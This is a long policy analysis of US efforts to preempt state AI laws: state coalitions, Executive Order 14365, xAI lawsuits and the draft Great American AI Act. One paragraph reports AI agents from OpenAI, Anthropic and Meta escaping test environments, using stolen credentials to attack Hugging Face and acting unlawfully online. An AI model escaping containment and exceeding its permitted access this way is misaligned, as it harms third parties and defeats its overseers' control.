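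State legislators also had their own network. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, began planning what became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group in May 2023. According to Pluribus News, more than 60 lawmakers were meeting by that September. A year later the group had over 200 members from more than 45 states, and Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas sat on its steering committee. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that gets over 90 per cent of its funding from the private sector, hosted the group, so industry money helped pay for the meetings where state legislators learned to write AI laws together.

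The working group also produced a model bill, which was one basis for the Virginia bill that the governor vetoed in March 2025. By then opponents of state AI laws were attacking the group's host, the Future of Privacy Forum. The think tank denied that it was importing European-style regulation, and on 25 February it withdrew from the group to protect its non-partisan reputation. Six weeks later a letter on the website of Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee (2025) accused it of trying to hide its work in support of President Biden's AI order.

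The group continued after it lost its host. On the day the 260 legislators wrote their letter, Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) named two members of the group's steering committee, the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione and the Virginia Democrat Michelle Maldonado, among the lawmakers fighting the ban. After the Senate vote, the committee told Andrews that the provision had "further united us".

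Maria Cantwell was the link between the states and the Senate. On 18 June she held a virtual press conference with Marsha Blackburn and the attorneys general of their two states, Nick Brown of Washington, a Democrat, and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican. According to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Brown listed three Washington laws that he thought the ban would void, on political deepfakes, fabricated sexual images and forged digital likenesses. Skrmetti said that meat producers and landlords had used AI to collude on prices, and that his office could probably still act against this under the ban's exemption for general laws. But he expected technology companies to argue that the exemption did not apply whenever a product had an AI component.

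Eleven days before Blackburn announced her deal with Cruz, she heard from her own state's attorney general that companies would litigate over the exemption, a problem that later helped to sink the deal. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, had also signed the governors' letter. This doesn't prove why she changed her mind, but because both men had publicly opposed the ban, she could abandon the deal without breaking with her party in Tennessee.

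The North Carolina attorney general's office claimed more than this, saying that a bipartisan group of attorneys general had "successfully defeated" the summer proposal (statement carried in NC Political News, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban*). Other campaigns were also pressing Blackburn, so the attorneys general could not have defeated it alone.

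Judging by the dates, the safety advocates probably did not build the alliance. The NCSL and the attorneys general had both objected more than two weeks before the first letter that the safety groups organised, and would very likely have objected without them. The advocates gave individual legislators, who rarely act together across 50 states, a way to object jointly, and 130 Republican signatures were useful when the ban's opponents needed Republican votes.

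### What the officials wanted

Weiser's separate letter best shows what an attorney general might accept in a trade. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he agreed with the industry that a patchwork of state rules creates unnecessary costs, and wrote that his own state's AI law had "much room for improvement". He would let Congress preempt state law in most areas if the federal standards were strong and state attorneys general could enforce them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly told MacKenzie in June that there was room to debate preempting a targeted set of laws alongside a federal framework.

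More attorneys general joined efforts on child safety than on preemption. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to the main AI companies about harm to children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Skrmetti helped lead that letter too. His stated grievance was with large technology companies in general. He had said in May that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough" to protect consumers from them.

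Republican legislators also argued for states' rights. Guffey asked whether it was constitutional to stop states from protecting their own citizens. At a joint online event in June, Dan Knodl, a Wisconsin Republican, said Congress shouldn't "put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are", Pluribus News reported.

Officials with these motives could still work with AI companies. In November 2025 Jackson and Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, announced an AI task force to develop basic safeguards, with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. That month they also co-led the letter against preemption.

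The safety advocates' central fear, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, hardly appears in any of this. In an open letter published by IAPP before the 2025 sessions, members of the working group named the risks as bias, inaccuracy and harm to society, and mentioned "unforeseen dangers" only in passing. The moratorium had united officials and advocates by threatening all their laws at once. They had much less reason to stay together if someone offered to spare the laws on children and consumers and remove only those on frontier developers. The White House tried roughly that in 2026, working on Republican states one at a time.

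### White House pressure on Republican states

The White House asked several Republican governors for their views before Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Sanders had led the governors in June, but her spokesman now said only that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration to win the race against China and protect Americans. Her tone had changed more than her position. Truthout quoted an analysis that still listed her, with Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, among the Republican governors opposing the order, and that described Democratic governors as silent.

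The drop was steeper among the attorneys general. Six days after the order, 23 of them told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, that it should not preempt state AI laws. The signatories listed in Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* include 21 Democrats, almost as many as in November, but only two Republicans, from Tennessee and Utah. Nine of the eleven Republicans who signed November's letter to Congress did not sign this time. The order is the obvious explanation, though some of the nine may have had other reasons, since a filing with a federal agency is narrower than a letter to Congress.

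Utah was the first state to come under direct pressure over a bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had spent five years at Google, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, assess their models' risks, report certain incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. PYMNTS reported that his bill, HB 286, won unanimous support in committee. On 12 February, the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that described the bill as "unfixable". Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) noted that officials gave no legal reasons.

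Governor Cox objected publicly a week later, and KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported his view that states should lead on AI policy. His objection didn't save the bill, and Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom it". In Florida, DeSantis's AI bill passed the state Senate, but Daniel Perez, the Republican Speaker of the House, refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view. Texas lawmakers, whose legislature was not in session, told David Dunmoyer of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation that they would "pause and wait".

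The pressure's effect was clearest in Tennessee and Nebraska, where Republican senators had introduced bills resembling the frontier transparency laws of California and New York. In Tennessee, Ken Yager told a committee on 7 April that he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion after a phone call that morning. He said it no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and applied only to chatbots. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Nebraska's bill had narrowed to chatbots too.

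Yager is the clearest case of a Republican official who changed his position. He kept the part of his bill that dealt with chatbots and dropped the part that mattered most to safety advocates. That choice fit what state officials had been asking for since May 2025, and it also suited the administration, whose order had exempted child-safety laws.

Other Republicans refused to give way. In March, 51 Republican legislators, 13 of them from Ohio, asked Trump to stop blocking state AI bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation published their appeal in Rocco's *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead*. Unlike the letters of 2025, it defended bills "aimed at mitigating risks" at leading AI companies as well as bills on children and deepfakes. In April, the Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that Fiefia was running for the Utah Senate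 with a pledge to tackle AI.

The legislators' next joint letter, on 16 June 2026, opposed a draft federal bill that would override state rules on AI model development for three years. The Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, and says that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped write the letter. Republican signatures had fallen from 130 to 103 during 2025, but they fell by only five in the following seven months, when the White House was pressing hardest. Democratic signatures dropped much further, from 176 to 104, perhaps because a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had co-written the draft bill. For a Republican legislator, signing a letter to Congress against preemption was evidently less politically risky than sponsoring a bill that the White House had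 singled out.

Even in June, the signatories defended state power over model development mainly by citing copyright, child abuse images in training data, discrimination and privacy. The attorneys general moved closer to the advocates' concern that autumn, after an accident involving AI agents. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment, used stolen credentials and carried out the attack. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that some of their agents had also got onto the open web and acted dangerously and unlawfully.

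In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties cited these events in a letter asking Congress to regulate AI development itself. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), they wanted federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents with public findings, and safety decisions made by people who are not under pressure to maximise profit. They also wanted development to proceed at "an intentional pace", which is close to a call for restraint, though they did not specify how slow that would be. They insisted that states keep their power to oversee the industry.

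Nick Brown had spoken about deepfakes and children at Cantwell's event. He now warned in a statement that inaction would lead to "potentially existential risks", according to KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026). Fewer of his colleagues would sign a letter about such risks than about protecting children. In early November, 45 attorneys general wrote to Congress again, about protecting children online.

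## The defense bill attempt and the executive order

After losing in July, Republican leaders looked for another bill that Congress could not easily refuse to pass. They chose the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and has passed every year for more than six decades. Few members like to vote against it, so leaders often attach unrelated measures to it. By November 2025 each chamber had passed its own version and leaders were negotiating a joint text. Anything they added at that stage would reach the floor as part of the package, without a separate vote like the one that had ended 99–1.

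The defense bill also freed supporters of preemption from the Byrd rule, so they no longer had to tie the measure to the budget. But senators could filibuster the defense bill, so supporters now needed at least seven votes from the other party, after failing in July to keep even their own party united.

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, pushed for the measure along with Cruz. Sacks, who had pressed Trump to support the July ban, still supported preemption. Trump had stayed out of the July fight in public, but in November he posted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted in WLF (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation commentary. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, the post came shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, who runs an organisation financed by Andreessen Horowitz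 and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The visit may have influenced Trump, but he may not have needed persuading, since according to Cruz he had privately liked the July compromise too.

Republican leaders did not publish the text they wanted to add to the defense bill. Trump had asked for a federal standard, but Transformer judged that Scalise and Cruz were again offering preemption without a meaningful federal standard. The July coalition re-formed to oppose preemption. It included Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates. State officials of both parties also objected, including 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress on 25 November. On Tuesday 2 December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption.

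By then the White House had a second plan. A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked in November, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had been among the critics of Blackburn's compromise in June, published an analysis of the draft on 20 November. That was twelve days before Scalise gave up, so Trump's advisers had been working on the order and the push in Congress at the same time.

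### The order, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the order's official text, has nine sections and fewer than 1,400 words.

In the order's first two sections, Trump complained that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that state laws increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into models. The only example he named was Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make AI models produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He wrote that his administration had to curb the most onerous state laws until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

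Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. Trump suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but he also allowed any other ground the Attorney General thought sound.

Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should challenge. The list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A hostile official could put the frontier transparency laws of California and New York in the second category.

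Section 5 gave Commerce 90 days to announce that states on the list could not receive "non-deployment" BEAD funds, the broadband programme money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. It also told other agencies to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could deny that funding to states with offending laws. A state that already had such a law could keep its grant by signing an agreement not to enforce the law for as long as it received the money.

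Two sections of the order directed independent regulators to act. Section 6 gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days after the Commerce list came out to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Section 7 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its own statute preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

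Section 8 called for a legislative recommendation to Congress and contained the order's only exemptions. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most data centre and computing infrastructure, or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Section 9 contained standard legal provisions. Sections 3 through 8 each gave Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a consulting or drafting role.

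*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) stressed how narrow the child-safety exemption is. It limits what Trump's advisers may ask Congress to do but does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. The White House nevertheless said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

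Bullock also noted that the final order dropped two passages from the leaked draft. One attacked California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law that Newsom signed in September 2025, and the other mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. Bullock called the change a minor win for people worried about AI safety. He thought the administration would still probably target SB 53, but he no longer considered it virtually certain.

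### What an order can do to a state law

The executive order did not block any state AI rules, although *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) described it as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of them. A president can direct federal officials but generally cannot cancel a state law, and every state AI law in force on 10 December was still in force on the 12th. To get rid of one, the administration had to persuade a court to strike it down, find a federal agency with the power to override it, or make it too expensive for the state to keep.

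Bullock thought the first two routes were unpromising. Courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as implicitly limiting state laws that interfere with interstate trade, and Andreessen Horowitz had argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws exceed that limit. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favours in-state businesses. The AI laws that the industry most disliked do not do this.

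Supporters of the argument therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), about an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court may strike down even a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that a law like New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, would do little to improve safety. Bullock replied that legislatures, not judges, normally decide whether a safety law's benefits justify its burdens. The court in *Pike* had distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety legislation.

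The regulators' powers looked just as weak. The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. An FTC policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, although a company could cite it in court. Bullock considers Colorado's law bad but found nothing in it that seems to require untruthful output, because it prohibits only discrimination that is already unlawful.

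He took the threat to funding more seriously. By one estimate, non-deployment BEAD money amounts to more than $21 billion. The order put it at risk for any state on the list, whereas the final version of the July ban would have exposed only states that opted in. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had never authorised such a condition. States could use the same argument for BEAD, but the programme's statute makes Commerce's decisions unusually hard to challenge. Even a state that won its case might wait years for the money, and Bullock thought this could deter some legislators.

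### What the agencies delivered

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January, a day early. The Justice Department's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), named the Attorney General or a designee as chair and drew members from the department's senior offices and Civil Division. Most of the other work was late, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April and WLF confirmed two months later.

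| What Trump ordered | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | 11 March | Still unpublished on 22 June |
| Conditions on BEAD money | 11 March | Still unpublished on 22 June |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | Proposed in July |
| FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list on 22 June |
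| Recommendation to Congress | No date set | Released in March |

The missing list held up the BEAD conditions as well as the FCC. The conditions were supposed to apply to the states on the list, so Commerce could not cut off funds as the order described until it had named the offending laws. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published on 14 June, found no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state.

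The FTC's draft was open for comment until 31 July, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Under the draft, the agency would pursue companies that secretly distort their systems' outputs to serve ends that users did not ask for, including ideological ones. According to PPC Land, the agency reasons that a developer may distort accurate outputs to avoid liability under a state ban on algorithmic discrimination, and that it deceives customers if it still advertises the product as accurate. On this view, federal law implicitly overrides the state's requirement.

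EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a comment to the FTC that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. It also argued that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. News From The States noted that the draft used Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example, though Colorado had already replaced that law.

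### The lawsuits

The Colorado law was the first state AI law the administration challenged in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the law from taking effect on 30 June. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law.

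The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It used neither of the grounds Trump had suggested. The law required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups, such as races or sexes, but it exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the department intervened, and the court blocked enforcement three days later.

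In his WLF commentary, Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but there is little evidence that the task force deserves the credit. The department's announcement never mentions it. The announcement quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil divisions, and only the Civil Division appears in the January memo. It is also unclear whether the constitutional argument succeeded, since the state had agreed to hold off before the court acted.

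Colorado was also unusually willing to give up its law. Its governor, Polis, had wanted Congress to preempt it, and legislators had already postponed it once. On 9 May the state House voted 57–6 for a replacement that drops the ban on algorithmic discrimination. From January 2027, the replacement instead requires disclosures about automated decisions and gives consumers certain rights. The suit may have hurried the legislators, but they had good reasons of their own to rewrite the law.

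Shortly after the department's move in Colorado, a law firm analysis by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, suggested that the move could encourage challenges to other state laws. The same company brought the next challenge. On 27 July xAI sued Minnesota over a law that bars websites and software makers from letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation. The law took effect on 1 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August arguing that the law goes further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the court should suspend the law.

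The district judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law on 4 September. He ruled mainly on timing, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing, which undercut its claim of urgent harm. He did not discuss whether its free speech claim was likely to succeed. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

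The Minnesota filing supports Bullock's warning about the exemption. The state said it had adopted the law to fight a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like xAI's image generator. Cruz, Blackburn and the White House had all promised to spare laws against such material, but the federal government still argued against this one in court.

A third xAI suit challenges a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they train their models on. The district court refused to suspend the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision. The Justice Department followed xAI into court in Colorado and Minnesota, but Jung expects it to have a harder time in cases it brings on its own. He also points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. None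 of the three xAI suits concerns the laws on catastrophic risk that safety advocates care most about.

### Whether the order deterred states

The best evidence that the executive order deterred state AI laws comes from Utah, Florida, Tennessee and Nebraska, Republican states where AI bills failed or were scaled back in the months after Trump signed it. But in Utah and Tennessee the White House relied on a memo and a phone call, neither of which required an executive order. Axios described these contacts with legislators as a "whack-a-mole approach" that stood in for a federal policy. The order may have made them more threatening by suggesting that a lawsuit or a funding cut could follow.

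Before any of this happened, Bullock had predicted that the order would put the most pressure on Republican states, because many of them are rural and need broadband money, and because their politicians have more to lose from a quarrel with Trump. The second reason fits the evidence better. Brennen had found no link between a state's broadband money and its AI laws, and Commerce had not yet set the conditions that would have put the money at risk. Yager's account of amending his bill in Tennessee also suggests party loyalty more than fear of losing a grant.

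Elsewhere the order had little visible effect. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Republican-run Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska were among the states that passed restrictions on chatbots. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill on frontier developers, and its sponsor, the Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the order, saying that Illinois was "pretty independent."

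Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and by Brennen's count slightly fewer had become law by July than by the same point a year earlier. State bills had also become narrower, but that began before the order. According to the Associated Press, legislators had stepped back from sweeping laws after governors vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the shift towards chatbots and children Trump caused. His administration's pressure can be matched to particular bills only in the four Republican states, and the Florida House Speaker who blocked the bill there may well have agreed with the White House anyway.

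### A weaker substitute or a better venue

Transformer saw the failure of the defense bill as a serious defeat for the industry, which had used political capital and gained nothing. Trump looked unable to control his party, and AI was becoming less popular while the industry waited. Leamer had already endorsed a federal framework that his side would have rejected as too broad six months earlier, and Transformer expected the industry to have to start from there next time. This assessment predates the signing of the order, but much of what followed supports it. Six months later, the administration had set up a task force and had one success against a law that Colorado was about to replace anyway, but it had not produced the list.

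The other interpretation is that the industry's allies had moved the fight to where their opponents were weaker. The coalition had won in July by making a few Republican senators afraid of a vote, but lawsuits, grant conditions and phone calls to state legislators don't require one. Industry arguments also reached the executive branch easily. The order's first ground for suing states resembles the commerce clause theory that Andreessen Horowitz had published three months earlier, and the firm had already made the complaint about 50 regimes burdening start-ups in its Action Plan comments to the White House. Many Republican officials who had raised objections with Congress, including most of the attorneys general, went quiet after Trump signed the order.

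This interpretation explains Utah and Tennessee better than the first does, but it overstates how reliable an ally the executive branch was. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House still preferred to let frontier developers police themselves that autumn, but it also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The roundup also reports that the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent security incidents. In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, this time to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The FTC and the Justice Department, both of which Trump had told to restrain the states, were now also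 looking into AI companies or the misuse of their products.

On balance the order was a weaker substitute for a statute, at least for the industry's main purpose, because a statute would have stopped every state at once, including California and New York. The order gave the White House leverage mainly over Republican legislators, who had passed few frontier laws, though it helped stop some of them from passing their first. The administration seems to have recognised these limits. In March 2026 it sent Congress the four-page recommendation that section 8 of the order had called for. Jung took this as a change of strategy, back towards Congress, the only branch that could preempt state laws broadly.

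## The 2026 federal bills

Both attempts at preemption in 2025 would have replaced state AI laws with little or nothing. In 2026 supporters of preemption tried to offer a federal substitute, starting with the White House's recommendations of 20 March. In June two members of the House released a 269-page draft bill that would have bound frontier developers as well as the states.

### The White House offer

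The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This would end state laws on frontier safety. States also could not penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their model, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. They would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

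In return, Congress would pass some federal rules, but hardly any for frontier developers. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would consider protecting people against digital copies of their voice or likeness, and would leave the copyright dispute over training data to the courts. For advanced models, the White House asked only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them and plan for any dangers, in consultation with their developers. It opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI.

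The White House was thus offering something to the parents and artists who had helped defeat the moratorium, but almost nothing to safety advocates. Maria Cantwell, who had led the Senate opposition in 2025, said the framework "identifies key areas to address", according to Lawfare. This fell short of an endorsement, but it suggests she was willing to negotiate. Marsha Blackburn had published her own draft two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

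Others thought the framework contained too little to negotiate over. Just Security's *Beware AI Preemption Trap* called it "thin on details", and Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that the framework was not tied to any bill and left the old disputes over children and state law unresolved.

### What the Great American AI Act would require

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had said that Congress can't preempt something with nothing, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Ted Lieu, who had led the House AI task force with him, and Sam Liccardo, a moderate, balked at preemption, according to the press report *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed to be his partner. She wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities,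 had moved her (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

The Great American AI Act came out on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced in Congress. Much of it concerns job losses, education, cybersecurity and research. The dispute was over its first title, which covers frontier AI.

The title covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that trains such a model counts as a frontier developer if its revenue exceeds $50 million, and as a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeds $500 million. The draft mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

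Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. The plan would have to cover how they secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the federal government about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

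Beyond disclosure, the draft would require each large developer to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, within a year and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the company was obeying the law and following its own plan, and judge whether the plan was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and receive their reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says CAISI's authorised budget would be $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now. State attorneys general could ask to see the reports and help enforce the federal rules, one of the conditions Phil Weiser of Colorado had set for accepting preemption.

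DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the federal transparency and audit sections would expire after three years, as would the preemption clause. In its own document, Trahan's office presented the expiry of preemption as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject, but did not mention that the safety rules would expire too.

### Which state laws would go

For those three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce laws on how companies deploy and use AI and laws that apply to everyone, and injured people could still sue under common law. This restriction is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

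Trahan's office expected the bill to preempt California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, which xAI is fighting in court, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. In practice, the states would lose their own statutes, and Congress would put similar duties in federal law.

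Bullock thought the list was too short. The draft defines development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting its training objectives, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe to release. Courts have also tended to judge a state law by its effect instead of its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state could not escape preemption by describing a rule about training as a rule about sales.

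On this reading, the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material, and the milder law that replaced Colorado's contested one. Bullock was unsure about the many state laws on children and chatbots, such as Idaho's. They regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but a company may have to change how it trains the model in order to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum raised the same difficulty. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children, but the text does not guarantee that. Blackburn's 2025 compromise with Cruz had failed over a very similar gap between promise and wording.

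### Who rejected the draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the draft within hours, saying it "does not meet the enormity" of the moment, in a statement quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. The letter from 203 state legislators followed twelve days later.

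Americans for Responsible Innovation began running ads in Massachusetts before the draft was released, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the bill would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. A year earlier, he had been willing to discuss preempting a targeted set of laws. The two statements are compatible, because a clause covering the development of any AI model is broad. But he objected to having a ceiling at all, so narrower wording might not have satisfied him.

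Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, was more open to a deal. He praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, and said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the draft failed that test because states had done much more on child safety and consumer protection.

Groups representing the AI industry also opposed the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). They had asked for a single national rule, but presumably not one with audits every six months and daily fines. Google had come closest to asking for something similar by proposing yearly audits. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.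 The free-market R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* had welcomed the administration's lighter version in March.

Three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress declared their support for the draft. Two of the Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, described it as a way to start work on a bipartisan bill. Peters conceded that it would not address every problem and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

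The 2025 coalition mostly held, but less firmly. Every Senate Democrat had opposed the moratorium, but three House Democrats put their names to this draft, and far fewer Democratic state legislators signed the June letter than had signed the previous one. The advocacy groups stayed opposed, but their reasons had changed. In 2025 they could all say that Congress was offering nothing in exchange for preemption. Now they disagreed about what it should offer. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", expected that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community and many child-safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly preempted only the three state frontier laws and others like them. His prediction has not been tested, and Carson's statement is evidence against it.

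### The case for a trade, and the case against

Bullock set out the cases for and against the draft more fully than either camp had. He called it the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier safety, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

His case for a trade begins with the federal government's capacity to regulate. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government will need to impose complex regulations, and only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority to do that well. But an agency can't build that expertise in a few months, so Congress should start now, even if the first rules are modest.

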